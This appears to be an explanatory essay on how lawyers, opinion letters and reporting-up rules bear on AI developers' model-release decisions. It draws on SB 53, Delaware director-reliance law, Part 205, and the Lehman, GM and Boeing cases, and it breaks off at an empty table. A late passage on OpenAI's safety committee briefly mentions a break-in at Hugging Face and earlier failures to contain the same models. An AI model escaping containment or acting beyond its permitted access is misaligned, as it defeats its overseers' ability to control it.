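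In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to block OpenAI and Sam Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If a court granted such an order, OpenAI's lawyers could forbid outright a release that violated it, because going ahead would be contempt of court.

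On the day Florida filed its request, OpenAI said it would halt the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of poor results in safety testing. No AI statute in force in the United States would clearly have required the halt.

A lawyer also has to consider whether the state laws will last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't repeal any state laws, so for now a California developer still has to obey SB 53.

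### A fine and a month's delay

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $24 billion and expects a new model to raise it by 10%. Each month of delay would cost it $200 million in revenue. The developer's framework requires a virus test that would take a month, and an executive wants to launch without it.

Skipping the test is one violation of SB 53, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. California's attorney general would have to prove 200 violations before the penalties matched the cost of waiting. Even a developer just above the $500 million threshold would lose about $4 million from the same delay. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier bill would have set penalties at up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If this model took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300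 million.

The EU's maximum fine would be $720 million. If the developer expected either the full fine or nothing, it would have a financial reason to wait once the chance of the fine exceeded about 28%.

Damages could matter more. Suppose that skipping the test adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that does $30 billion of harm, and that victims would recover half of their losses on average. They might recover only part because they can't prove that the model caused the harm, or because others were also to blame.

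| | Delay for a month | Launch now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost revenue | $200 million | None |
| SB 53 penalty | None | $1 million |
| Expected damages the developer pays | None | $150 million |
| Total for the developer | $200 million | $151 million |
| Expected harm to other people, before damages | None | $300 million |

With these numbers, the developer gains about $49 million by launching, although the expected harm to others is larger than the revenue it would lose by waiting. Almost all of the legal deterrent comes from liability. If the developer would have spent half of the lost revenue on running the model, waiting costs only $100 million, and liability is enough to make it wait. But a developer can't pay more than it owns. If the disaster did $1 trillion of harm and the company were worth $100 billion, victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses, however good their case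 was.

A lawyer can supply the statutory penalties and make a reasonable guess about what victims could prove. But the one percentage point matters most, and it has to come from the people who test the model. Without it, an estimate of "legal risk" may include only the fines.

### A narrow question and convenient facts

A law firm's honest answer to a narrow question can become legal cover when an executive passes it on. The firm might advise that SB 53 doesn't forbid a Friday launch, as long as the developer has followed its own framework. The executive might then tell the board only that outside counsel has confirmed compliance with California's AI safety law.

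A law firm can also reason correctly from facts that turn out to be wrong. Lawyers can't check everything, so their opinions normally list assumptions, such as that the model is no more capable than the version tested in June. If engineers trained it further in July, the opinion no longer covers the model the company is about to release, and people who read only the conclusion won't notice.

A dispute over Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, a gas pipeline business, shows how a legal opinion can depend on its assumptions. Boardwalk's controlling company could buy out the other investors if a law firm gave an opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was likely to lower the rates it could charge. In 2018 the firm Baker Botts gave that opinion, and the buyout went ahead for about $1.5 billion. A Delaware trial judge found in 2021 that the firm had relied on unrealistic assumptions to reach the result its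 client wanted, and he awarded the investors about $690 million. A higher court later overturned the award because the controlling company had relied on advice from a second law firm.

### Putting a price on a violation

From about 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. By the summer of 2015 American regulators were close to finding out. Shareholders later sued the company for not warning them sooner. In its 2016 defence, Volkswagen said it had taken advice from an American law firm in August 2015 and had expected fines to be manageable. It pointed to the largest comparable penalty until then, $100 million over about 1.1 million cars, or roughly $91 a car.

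At that rate, the penalty for the 482,000 American cars first identified would have been about $44 million. The statute allowed up to $37,500 a car, or about $18 billion in total. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle claims in the United States, mostly to buy back the cars and compensate their owners. The next year it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid another $4.3 billion.

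This is Volkswagen's own account, and it supported the company's argument that executives had no reason to foresee a disaster for shareholders. The advice also came years after the cheating began, so it does not show that lawyers approved the cheating. But the estimate does show the risk of relying on past fines, because the earlier case was about overstated fuel economy, while Volkswagen had deliberately cheated on tests and then misled regulators about it.

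There are even fewer precedents for AI, so a lawyer has little past practice from which to estimate SB 53 penalties. The first case that involves deaths would probably look nothing like the earlier ones.

Clients need to know what could happen if they break a law, and lawyers can properly tell them. Under California's conduct rules, lawyers may discuss the legal consequences of any plan but may not recommend or assist conduct that they know violates a law. So a lawyer may tell the developer in the example that skipping the test risks a $1 million penalty, but may not then help it launch without the test. Directors face a similar limit. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". In other words, directors can't defend a knowing violation by showing that it was profitable.

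A clear answer from a lawyer is valuable because it restricts what both the lawyer and the directors can do. If the lawyer says "this launch would violate SB 53", the lawyer has to stop helping and the directors can't treat the fine as a business expense. If the lawyer says "there is some regulatory exposure, probably under $1 million", the lawyer can keep helping and the directors can go ahead with the launch.

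### Lehman and the English opinion

The investment bank Lehman Brothers borrowed heavily through repos, in which a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan. In a version called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash and recorded the deal as a sale. It did this just before the end of each quarter and used the cash to pay debts, so its published accounts made it look smaller and safer. Then it borrowed again to buy the securities back.

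To record a sale, Lehman needed a legal opinion that it had really given up the securities. Lehman acknowledged in its accounting policy that lawyers could not give this opinion under American law. The London firm Linklaters gave one under English law, addressed to Lehman's English subsidiary, so Lehman moved American securities to that subsidiary and did the deals there.

Lehman used Repo 105 to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of May 2008. The bank reported net leverage, a measure of its borrowing relative to its capital, of 12.1; it would otherwise have been 13.9. Lehman went bankrupt that September. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, concluded in 2010 that there was enough evidence to bring claims against several executives and the auditor, Ernst & Young.

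Linklaters replied that the examiner had not criticised its opinions or suggested that they were wrong, and that it knew of nothing that would justify criticism. The firm's letter answered a question about English property law and didn't address whether Lehman's accounts misled American investors. Lehman's case differs slightly from ordinary opinion shopping, because Lehman arranged its business so that the relevant question had a convenient answer.

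An AI developer could do something similar by choosing which company in its group launches a model, or in which country. An opinion that the launch is lawful there could be correct without addressing the risk to people elsewhere. A director who sees such an opinion should ask why the developer chose that country and whether any law firm declined to give an opinion under the law of the developer's home state.

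### GPT-4 Turbo and the approval nobody gave

The examples so far involve real advice that people stretched or misused, but at OpenAI the advice allegedly did not exist. In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court played recorded testimony from Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that Murati said Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said "No".

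Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She made sure the model went through the board. Press reports of this testimony don't name the model. But memos that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sent to other directors in 2023 describe what appears to be the same exchange, and identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo. According to the memos, Kwon replied to Murati on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative later called the matter "not a big deal".

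Murati now runs a competing company, and the lawsuit came from another competitor, so both had reasons to make Altman look bad. But she was under oath, and Kwon's reported message dates from the time. She also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman probably told her something that the general counsel did not recognise. She called it a false statement in her testimony, though an outsider can't rule out that Altman misunderstood an earlier conversation with Kwon.

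OpenAI's response may be right about the immediate consequences, because the model went through the safety review. But the review happened only because Murati checked. If she had trusted the message, the model could have skipped the review based on legal advice that no lawyer remembered giving.

The lawyers here were OpenAI's own staff, so the episode is weak evidence of how outside firms behave. But it suggests that a false second-hand claim of legal approval would be harder to catch if it were attributed to an outside firm. Murati knew Kwon and could message him to check. Most employees don't know which partner at an outside firm advised on a launch, and may think they aren't allowed to ask. The firm may never hear that anyone has quoted it.

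A company could prevent most of this by requiring the lawyer to send written approval directly to the person responsible for a safety step before anyone skips it because "legal approved it." OpenAI's directors had a similar problem with safety approvals. In December 2022 Altman reportedly assured them that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

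### When directors may rely on advice

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law says that directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on information and opinions from officers, employees or board committees. The same applies to an outside expert's advice if the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and if the expert was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

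There are good reasons for this rule. Directors can't personally check every contract and test report, and few sensible people would join a board if a lawyer's honest mistake could ruin them. But it also rewards a board for having advice in the file. In Brehm v. Eisner, a 2000 case about an enormous severance payment at Disney, Delaware's supreme court listed ways to overcome the protection. Several would matter in a dispute about an AI release:

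- The directors did not actually rely on the expert. A legal memo that arrives after the launch decision is no help.
- They did not rely in good faith, perhaps because they already knew that an assumption in the memo was false.
- They could not reasonably believe that the subject was within the expert's competence. A law firm's view that a model is unlikely to help terrorists fails this test unless the firm has relevant experts.
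- They were at fault for a careless choice of expert.
- The problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said.

The third of these is the most useful because it makes the difference between "lawful" and "safe" matter in court. Directors who rely on a law firm's letter for a question about SB 53 are well protected, but they shouldn't be if they rely on it for a question about viruses.

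It is less clear when directors can rely on second-hand reports of legal advice. Because section 141(e) also covers statements by officers, a director may be protected if the chief executive says that lawyers have cleared a launch, even if the lawyers haven't. The main limit comes from Smith v. Van Gorkom, a 1985 case in which directors agreed to sell a company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. Neither he nor the directors had read the merger agreement. The court held that the directors could not rely on his talk as a report, because he didn't know enough about the deal and they hadn't questioned him. A director who is told that lawyers have approved a launch should at least ask to see their written advice.

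The Boardwalk case is less encouraging. Delaware's supreme court reversed the $690 million award in 2022 because another law firm, Skadden, had advised that it would be reasonable to rely on Baker Botts's opinion. The litigation continued on other grounds. The court was applying the partnership's own contract, which protected decisions made in reliance on experts, rather than section 141(e). But the reasoning would appeal to any board worried about liability. Skadden did not have to be right about the pipeline's rates for its advice to protect the people who relied on it. A developer could hire one firm to approve a launch and another to say that the first seems reliable, without either firm looking at the tests.

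The protection also has limits that executives may overlook. Section 141(e) covers directors, so a chief executive who makes a release decision as an officer can't simply claim it. It doesn't stop injured people or regulators from suing the company. And a defendant who relies on legal advice as a defence normally has to reveal it, because courts don't let people use privilege to hide advice they are using as evidence. The other side can then see what question the firm answered and what it knew.

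Legal advice can also help a company under SB 53, which exempts a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. A lawyer's review is evidence of both. Developers therefore have a good reason to have lawyers check their safety statements, but less reason to tell those lawyers about test results that would make the statements look unreasonable.

### What a useful opinion contains

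American tax lawyers have already dealt with many of these problems, because companies used to buy opinion letters to protect themselves from penalties on dubious tax shelters. US Treasury rules now require written tax advice to rest on reasonable assumptions and to consider all relevant facts that the adviser knows or should know. The adviser can't unreasonably rely on a client's statements or take into account the chance that nobody will audit the return. Tax lawyers also commonly say how confident they are, with "more likely than not" meaning a better than even chance of winning.

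No equivalent rules exist for advice on AI releases, but a board could ask for the same things. A useful written opinion would include:

- The exact question, who asked it, and anything the client told the firm to leave out.
- The model version and the main test results, in numbers, with the source of each fact. The opinion should mark which facts the firm checked and which it assumed.
- A separate answer for each law, with the firm's confidence in it. If a launch would break a law, the opinion should say so before it discusses penalties.
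- The largest plausible loss as well as the usual fine, including damages to people outside the company.
- What would change the answer, such as further training or a new test result, and a date after which nobody should rely on it.
- Any earlier advice on the same question that the firm knows about, including another firm's refusal.
- A short summary that staff can quote, and the name of a lawyer they can call to check it.

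In a poor opinion for the developer that wants to skip its virus test, a lawyer might write, "Subject to the assumptions below, we see no material legal impediment to the launch." A better lawyer would write, "Your framework requires a virus test that you have not finished. Launching before you finish it would violate SB 53. If you finish the test and meet the framework's other conditions, we know of no American law that forbids the launch. We have not assessed whether the model is safe, and nobody should cite this letter as evidence that it is."

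The better version takes no longer to read, but it may cost more to write because the firm has to look at the framework and find out which tests are finished. Some firms will also resist it because naming the missing test creates a record. The letter should be privileged, but it could be disclosed if the developer later relies on it in court. An executive who wants legal cover will usually prefer the first version, so the directors should specify what the opinion must contain before anyone requests it.

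## Taking a concern up to the board

A law firm may tell a developer's general counsel that a launch would break the law, and the directors may never learn of the advice. In some cases, American conduct rules require the firm to take the matter past the executives to the board, which lawyers call reporting up. Model Rule 1.13, in versions that vary by state, applies to lawyers for every kind of organisation. Part 205, a federal rule adopted after Enron's collapse, covers fewer lawyers and fewer kinds of wrongdoing, but requires lawyers to report on less evidence.

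### Rule 1.13 clause by clause

*Rule 1.13* (2022), in the model text of the American Bar Association (ABA), has seven clauses:

- (a) The lawyer's client is the organisation.
- (b) A lawyer who knows of certain kinds of wrongdoing must act in the organisation's interest, normally by reporting up.
- (c) If the board won't deal with a clear violation of law, the lawyer may sometimes tell outsiders.
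- (d) Lawyers whom the organisation hired to investigate or defend an alleged violation don't get that permission.
- (e) A lawyer who loses the job for reporting up, or resigns in such circumstances, must make sure that the board finds out about the departure.
- (f) The lawyer must tell executives who the client is when their interests conflict with the organisation's.
- (g) The lawyer may also represent an executive, but if the organisation has to consent, someone other than that executive must do it.

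Clause (b) applies only if the lawyer knows, not merely suspects, that someone in the company is breaking the law or a legal duty to the company, or intends to. The matter must relate to the lawyer's own work, so a copyright firm that hears by chance about a failed virus test probably has no duty to report it. The violation must also be likely to cause substantial injury to the organisation. California's version is a little stricter on lawyers. They must know what the executive is doing, but the duty applies even if they didn't realise it was illegal and harmful, as long as they should have.

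The injury condition can exclude violations that matter a great deal to the public. The developer in the earlier example has annual revenue of $24 billion, and the maximum fine under SB 53 for skipping its virus test is about 0.004% of that. A lawyer who looked only at the fine could decide that the company faced no substantial injury. Considering lawsuits and lost customers would probably change that conclusion, but injuries to the people the model might hurt would still count only by what they would cost the company.

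The ABA strengthened clause (b) in 2003. The older wording, which still appears in a text posted by a Kansas district court, required lawyers to weigh matters such as the seriousness of the violation when deciding how to proceed. Going to higher authority was one option, alongside asking the executive to reconsider or suggesting a second legal opinion. Since 2003 lawyers have had to go to higher authority unless they reasonably believe the organisation's interests don't require it. The same amendment added the permission to tell outsiders and the duty to inform the board of a dismissal. The law firm Pillsbury's *Ethics and Professional Responsibility For Attorneys in Securities Transactions* describes the change as part of a wider trend towards heavier duties on lawyers.

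Higher authority can mean a more senior executive, but for a serious enough matter it means the organisation's highest authority. According to a comment published by the North Carolina State Bar, that is ordinarily the board, though the law sometimes gives the final say to the independent directors.

### Section 307 and Part 205

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 307 gave the SEC 180 days to write conduct rules for lawyers, including a duty to report evidence of wrongdoing to the company's general counsel or chief executive and then, if necessary, to its directors. The SEC issued these rules as *Part 205* (2003), which took effect that August.

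Part 205 covers lawyers, in-house or outside, who work for a company with registered shares and who "appear and practise" before the SEC. The phrase extends beyond courtroom work to advising on any document that the lawyer knows the company will file. The ABA wanted to limit the rule to lawyers with significant responsibility for securities compliance. A group of 50 academics replied that companies would then minimize the number of lawyers with that responsibility. The SEC mostly sided with the academics in its *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), but it excluded lawyers who draft a contract without knowing that it will end up in a filing.

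A lawyer must report credible evidence of a material violation, which the rule defines with an awkward double negative. The duty applies if it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer *not* to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. The SEC explained that "reasonably likely" means more than a mere possibility but can mean less than a 50% chance. Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented on the draft wanted a higher bar, under which lawyers would have to report only if they actually believed that a violation had occurred or was coming. That proposal failed, but the double negative still leaves lawyers some room not to report. If nine out of ten prudent lawyers looking at the same evidence think a violation is reasonably likely, and the tenth has decent grounds to disagree, a lawyer who stays silent can argue that there was no duty to report.

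Once the duty applies, the lawyer follows these steps:

1. The lawyer reports the evidence at once to the general counsel, or to both the general counsel and the chief executive.
2. The general counsel makes whatever inquiry seems appropriate and tells the lawyer the result.
3. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer goes to the board's audit committee. A company without one must have another committee of non-employee directors hear the report, or the whole board.
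4. A lawyer who is still dissatisfied must explain why to the executives and directors who received the report.

A lawyer who reasonably thinks telling the executives would be futile may start with the directors. Going beyond the fourth step to tell the SEC is optional.

An associate at a law firm only has to tell the supervising partner to satisfy Part 205, and the partner then takes over the duty. If the partner does nothing, the associate may take the concern further but doesn't have to. At a firm where one partner's income depends on the client, that partner will usually decide whether the client hears about the problem.

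| | Model Rule 1.13 | Part 205 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers covered | Any lawyer for an organisation | Lawyers who advise on SEC matters for companies with registered shares |
| Violations covered | Breach of any law that could be imputed to the organisation, or of a duty to it | Material breach of securities law, fiduciary duty or "similar" law |
| Certainty needed | Knowledge | A reasonable likelihood |
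| Harm needed | Likely substantial injury to the organisation | None beyond materiality |

### What counts as an appropriate response

Under Part 205, the lawyer can stop after receiving an "appropriate response", which takes one of three forms. The lawyer may reasonably believe that there was no violation. The company may fix the problem. Or, with the consent of the board or a suitable committee, the company may have another lawyer review the evidence, and then either carry out that lawyer's recommendations or learn that it has a "colorable defense", a respectable argument to use in an investigation or lawsuit.

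Some commenters wanted lawyers to be able to rely completely on the general counsel's assurance. The SEC refused, because the general counsel could then end any inquiry by replying that there was no violation. The assurance counts, but the lawyer also has to consider how strong the evidence is, how serious the violation would be and how thoroughly the company investigated.

The third form is the weakest. A lawyer can make a respectable argument for a client they think has probably broken the law, so a company can satisfy the rule without showing that the reporting lawyer was wrong. The SEC required the directors' consent so that a general counsel couldn't quietly hire a second lawyer to produce a weak defence. It also noted that no company has a right to use lawyers to conceal a continuing violation or plan a new one.

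A company can also set up a qualified legal compliance committee in advance. The committee must have at least one audit committee member, two other directors who don't work for the company, and written procedures for handling reports confidentially. It can order an investigation, hire experts, recommend a remedy and tell the SEC if the company ignores its recommendation.

Lawyers have reason to like such a committee because reporting to it fulfills their duty, and they don't have to judge the company's response. This could be an advantage for an AI developer, since few securities lawyers can tell whether a company has properly answered a question about a virus test, and the committee could hire someone who can. But the rule also lets the reporting lawyer stop paying attention to the problem, even though that lawyer may be the only person outside the company who knows about it.

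### When danger becomes a violation

Neither rule requires lawyers to report a decision just because it is dangerous. If a developer truthfully announces that its new model may help terrorists, follows its own framework and releases the model anyway, its lawyers may not have to report anything. Part 205 is narrower here than Rule 1.13, because a breach of an AI safety law counts only if it is "similar" to a breach of securities law or fiduciary duty, and Part 205 doesn't define "similar". A false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, looks similar enough to securities fraud. It is harder to say whether skipping a virus test is similar enough.

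A danger can still become a violation if safety rules cover it or if the company misleads investors about it. The aircraft maker Boeing is an example of both. Two of its 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Under US law, a dangerous aircraft is mainly a matter for the aviation regulator, but Boeing's press release after the first crash also made it a matter for the SEC. The release described the plane as being as safe as any that had ever flown, although Boeing had already identified a safety problem in the flight control software. In 2022 the SEC charged the company with misleading investors, and Boeing paid $200 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

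The other route is through the directors' duty of oversight. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, shareholders of a healthcare company sued its directors over illegal payments to doctors that cost the company about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. The Delaware judge approved a modest settlement, but wrote that directors can be liable for a sustained failure to ensure a reporting system exists. Delaware's supreme court later held that directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the problems it reveals. Shareholders have to show bad faith, and for years almost every such claim failed.

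*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made these claims easier to bring where safety is central to the business. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the company's board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and that managers did not pass on earlier bad test results. Delaware's supreme court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 another Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors, who allegedly had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and treated the first crash as a public relations problem. That case settled for $237.5 million. Neither court held a trial, so these rulings concern what shareholders alleged.

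An AI developer's directors could face the same claim if they never asked about dangerous capabilities. Part 205's definition of a breach of fiduciary duty includes "abdication of duty". However, oversight claims are strongest when the company has broken a law. After hackers used the software company SolarWinds to get into thousands of its customers' systems, a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight claim in 2022, partly because the shareholders hadn't alleged that SolarWinds broke any cybersecurity law. Directors have much more freedom over ordinary business risks, however large. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act therefore do more than their small fines suggest, because they make some safety failures illegal, and directors can't consciously ignore violations of law.

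OpenAI may be an exception. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it promise that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the promise is now in the company's founding documents. If investors' desire for revenue led OpenAI's directors to approve a release they thought too dangerous, the directors would arguably breach a duty to the company even if the release broke no AI law. Nobody has tested this in court, and few directors would put such a motive in writing.

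### Which AI developers Part 205 covers

A company comes under Part 205 when its shares are registered with the SEC or when it has filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its filing. It filed publicly on 26 October and sold its shares in November. The cover of the October filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), lists seven lawyers from Wilson Sonsini and four from Anthropic's own staff. All eleven were almost certainly subject to Part 205 by 26 October.

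The rule also covers companies that a listed company controls, if the lawyer is acting for the parent's benefit. It can therefore reach lawyers at Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, and at xAI, which SpaceX acquired earlier in the year. SpaceX went public in June, raising a record $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are also listed. But a British lawyer at DeepMind who doesn't advise on American law is exempt.

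OpenAI is probably not covered yet. It too has submitted a confidential draft, ABC News reported in June (*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but the SEC's staff generally don't treat such a draft as a filing. In September Sam Altman said the company wouldn't rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December it was planning to sell shares in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Until it files publicly, its outside lawyers have only the state versions of Rule 1.13 to follow.

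Even at a listed developer, the rule doesn't cover many of the lawyers who matter most. A firm that advises on whether a launch complies with SB 53, but doesn't work on securities filings, isn't practising before the SEC.

### A risk report that the tests contradict

Suppose a publicly traded developer has published a risk report saying that its newest model gives beginners no meaningful help with a key step in making a dangerous virus. The draft of its annual report to the SEC repeats the claim. An associate at the law firm reviewing the draft checks the supporting documents and finds an internal evaluation in which 4 of 40 beginners completed the step without the model and 14 of 40 completed it with the model. If the model made no difference, a gap that large would appear only about once in a hundred times.

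The associate asks the researchers whether they tested the model on sale, and they say yes. She tells the partner in charge, which satisfies her own duty under Part 205.

The partner has to decide whether a prudent lawyer could reasonably doubt that a violation is likely. The statement certainly looks false, but to be a violation it must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For uncertain events, the US Supreme Court weighs their probability against their size. Say the model brings in $2.4 billion a year and there is a 25% chance that regulators or customers would force it off the market for six months if the result became public. The expected loss is $300 million, or a bit over 1% of the developer's revenue. That seems small, but investors also care whether they can believe management about safety, and a disaster could cost far more. A cautious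 partner would report it, and this one emails the evaluation to the general counsel the same day.

What happens next depends on the reply.

| General counsel's reply | Is it an appropriate response? |
| --- | --- |
| "Our scientists don't agree with that test. There's no violation." | Not by itself. The partner needs to know why they disagree |
| "The researchers were mistaken. They tested a version without the safeguards. With them, 5 of 40 succeeded." | Probably, if the partner sees the new results |
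| "We'll correct both documents before we file." | Yes, once the company does it |
| "The audit committee has agreed to another firm's review, and we'll hold the filing until it's done." | Yes, if the company then carries out what the firm recommends |
| "We'll file on time. If anyone sues, we have a good defence." | No. The company is planning a new violation |

If the reply is inadequate or doesn't come within a reasonable time, the partner goes to the audit committee. With a filing deadline two weeks away, a reasonable time might be a few days. The committee can delay the filing, question the researchers or bring in its own lawyers. If the partner still isn't satisfied, she has to tell the general counsel, the chief executive and the committee why.

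Suppose the process works, and the annual report now says that beginners did better with the model in one internal study. That satisfies Part 205, but the model is still on sale. The correction informs investors and may prompt questions from regulators, so it could well lead to better safeguards, but the rule did not require the partner to argue for them.

If the same firm had been advising only on the launch, Part 205 wouldn't apply. Under Rule 1.13, the partner's duty would depend on whether she knew the company was breaking the law. She might not know, because the researchers could be wrong and SB 53 excuses false statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. An honest lawyer could therefore have a duty to tell the directors about a sentence in the annual report but not about the same sentence in the risk report.

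### General Motors and the ignition switch

The best-documented case of outside lawyers' safety warnings failing to reach a board comes from General Motors (GM). From the early 2000s, GM sold small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. Engineers knew about the stalling by 2005, but they classed it as a customer convenience issue and didn't connect it with the airbags. A fund that GM later set up accepted claims for 124 deaths.

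GM's board hired Anton Valukas, the examiner in the Lehman bankruptcy, to find out why the recall took until 2014. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014) shows that by 2007 the legal department's files held a Wisconsin state trooper's report linking the switch to airbags that had failed to open. In October 2010, outside counsel defending GM over a fatal Cobalt crash warned its in-house lawyers that a jury might award punitive damages, which punish a company for especially bad conduct.

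In July 2011 the in-house lawyers arranged a meeting with engineers, and GM assigned an investigator, but the investigation made little progress for more than two years. Meanwhile the family of Brooke Melton, a nurse who had died in a Cobalt in Georgia, hired an expert who took the switches apart. He found that GM had changed the part in later cars without changing its number, so GM's own engineers had been unable to explain why only the older cars had the problem. In July 2013 King & Spalding, GM's outside firm in the family's lawsuit, warned that a jury would almost certainly find the switch defective and that the family could argue that GM had done nothing about it for nine years. The firm recommended settling, and GM paid $5 million that September.

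The warnings stopped with the lawyers who managed GM's lawsuits. Michael Millikin, the general counsel, said he first learned of the defect in February 2014, after GM had decided on the recall, and the board heard about it that month too. One reason was that in-house lawyers could settle cases for up to $5 million without Millikin's approval, so whether a case reached him depended on how expensive it was rather than whether it suggested more people would die. GM could have settled twenty deaths for $2 million each, $40 million in total, without his approval. Another reason was that GM had asked outside counsel what each case was worth, so they wrote about juries and settlement values and left the recall to someone else. Valukas also found that many people at GM thought the engineers had to identify the exact cause before anyone could act.

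This account should be read with caution because Valukas's firm had worked for GM before, and some critics thought it convenient that he found no cover-up by senior executives. But no one disputes that the letters exist, and in 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million in a criminal case and admitted that it had concealed the defect from its regulator.

The reporting-up rules were in force throughout and don't seem to have helped. Lawyers who defend crash cases don't normally practise before the SEC, so Part 205 would not have covered them. Under Rule 1.13, they could say they didn't know of a violation, because federal law required GM to notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a car had a safety defect, and GM hadn't formally made that determination. But Rule 1.13 didn't prevent the outside lawyers from calling Millikin, GM's general counsel.

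GM's directors also benefited in court from not having been told. A Delaware judge dismissed shareholders' oversight claim against them in 2015 because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the system's failure to report this one didn't show bad faith. A written warning gives directors the chance to act, but it also makes it much harder for them to defend themselves afterwards if they don't. An executive who wants to protect the board may see this legal risk as a reason not to send the warning.

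After the scandal, Millikin required his staff to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before it settled or went to trial, with attention to unresolved engineering questions. An AI developer could adopt the same rule with little effort. Law firms that defend it against families who blame a chatbot for a suicide, for example, may see a pattern in the complaints before its safety team does.

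### Who would hear the warning at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints those directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and had caused others by requesting more information, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He said the committee had met no resistance.

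This makes the committee the most useful audience for a warning about a release, but outside counsel may have trouble reaching it. A firm that represents only the company would normally report to the company's board. The committee belongs to a different organisation, so the firm might need the company's permission to share confidential information with it. But nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and Kolter may observe its meetings, so a report to the full board would probably reach him. If OpenAI goes public, lawyers will report to the company's audit committee under Part 205, and a report could stop there without reaching Kolter.

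The committee also has to know enough to use its power. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the same models. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties from the company's compliance chief and outside counsel. That training may be good, but the nonprofit would do better to get some of its advice from lawyers who don't depend on the company. The coalition is a critic of OpenAI and could work only from public information, so the committee may have more help than the coalition knows of.

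The formal route is simpler at Anthropic, where a lawyer covered by Part 205 would go from the general counsel to the audit committee. That committee has a right to independent advice, because federal law lets a listed company's audit committee hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. But audit committees exist mainly to supervise accounts, and under Anthropic's safety policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the release decisions. The directors could overrule them, as any board can. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, shortly before the share offering. It had seven seats, four of them for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill, but one of the four was vacant, and the chief executive could break a tie. If a warning about a launch he supported had reached the board then, three votes against him might not have been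 enough to stop it. But loops expected the rules to change before the offering.

Outside lawyers are unlikely to take a concern to the trust itself, because in legal terms it is a shareholder, and a company's lawyers don't normally take confidential concerns to shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who can elect and remove directors but have no stated power to stop a release. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep largely running the company through a special class of share, which would limit the trust's influence. It doesn't seem to be public whether the trustees have their own lawyers.

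| Body | Power over a release | Would outside counsel normally report to it? | Own lawyers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
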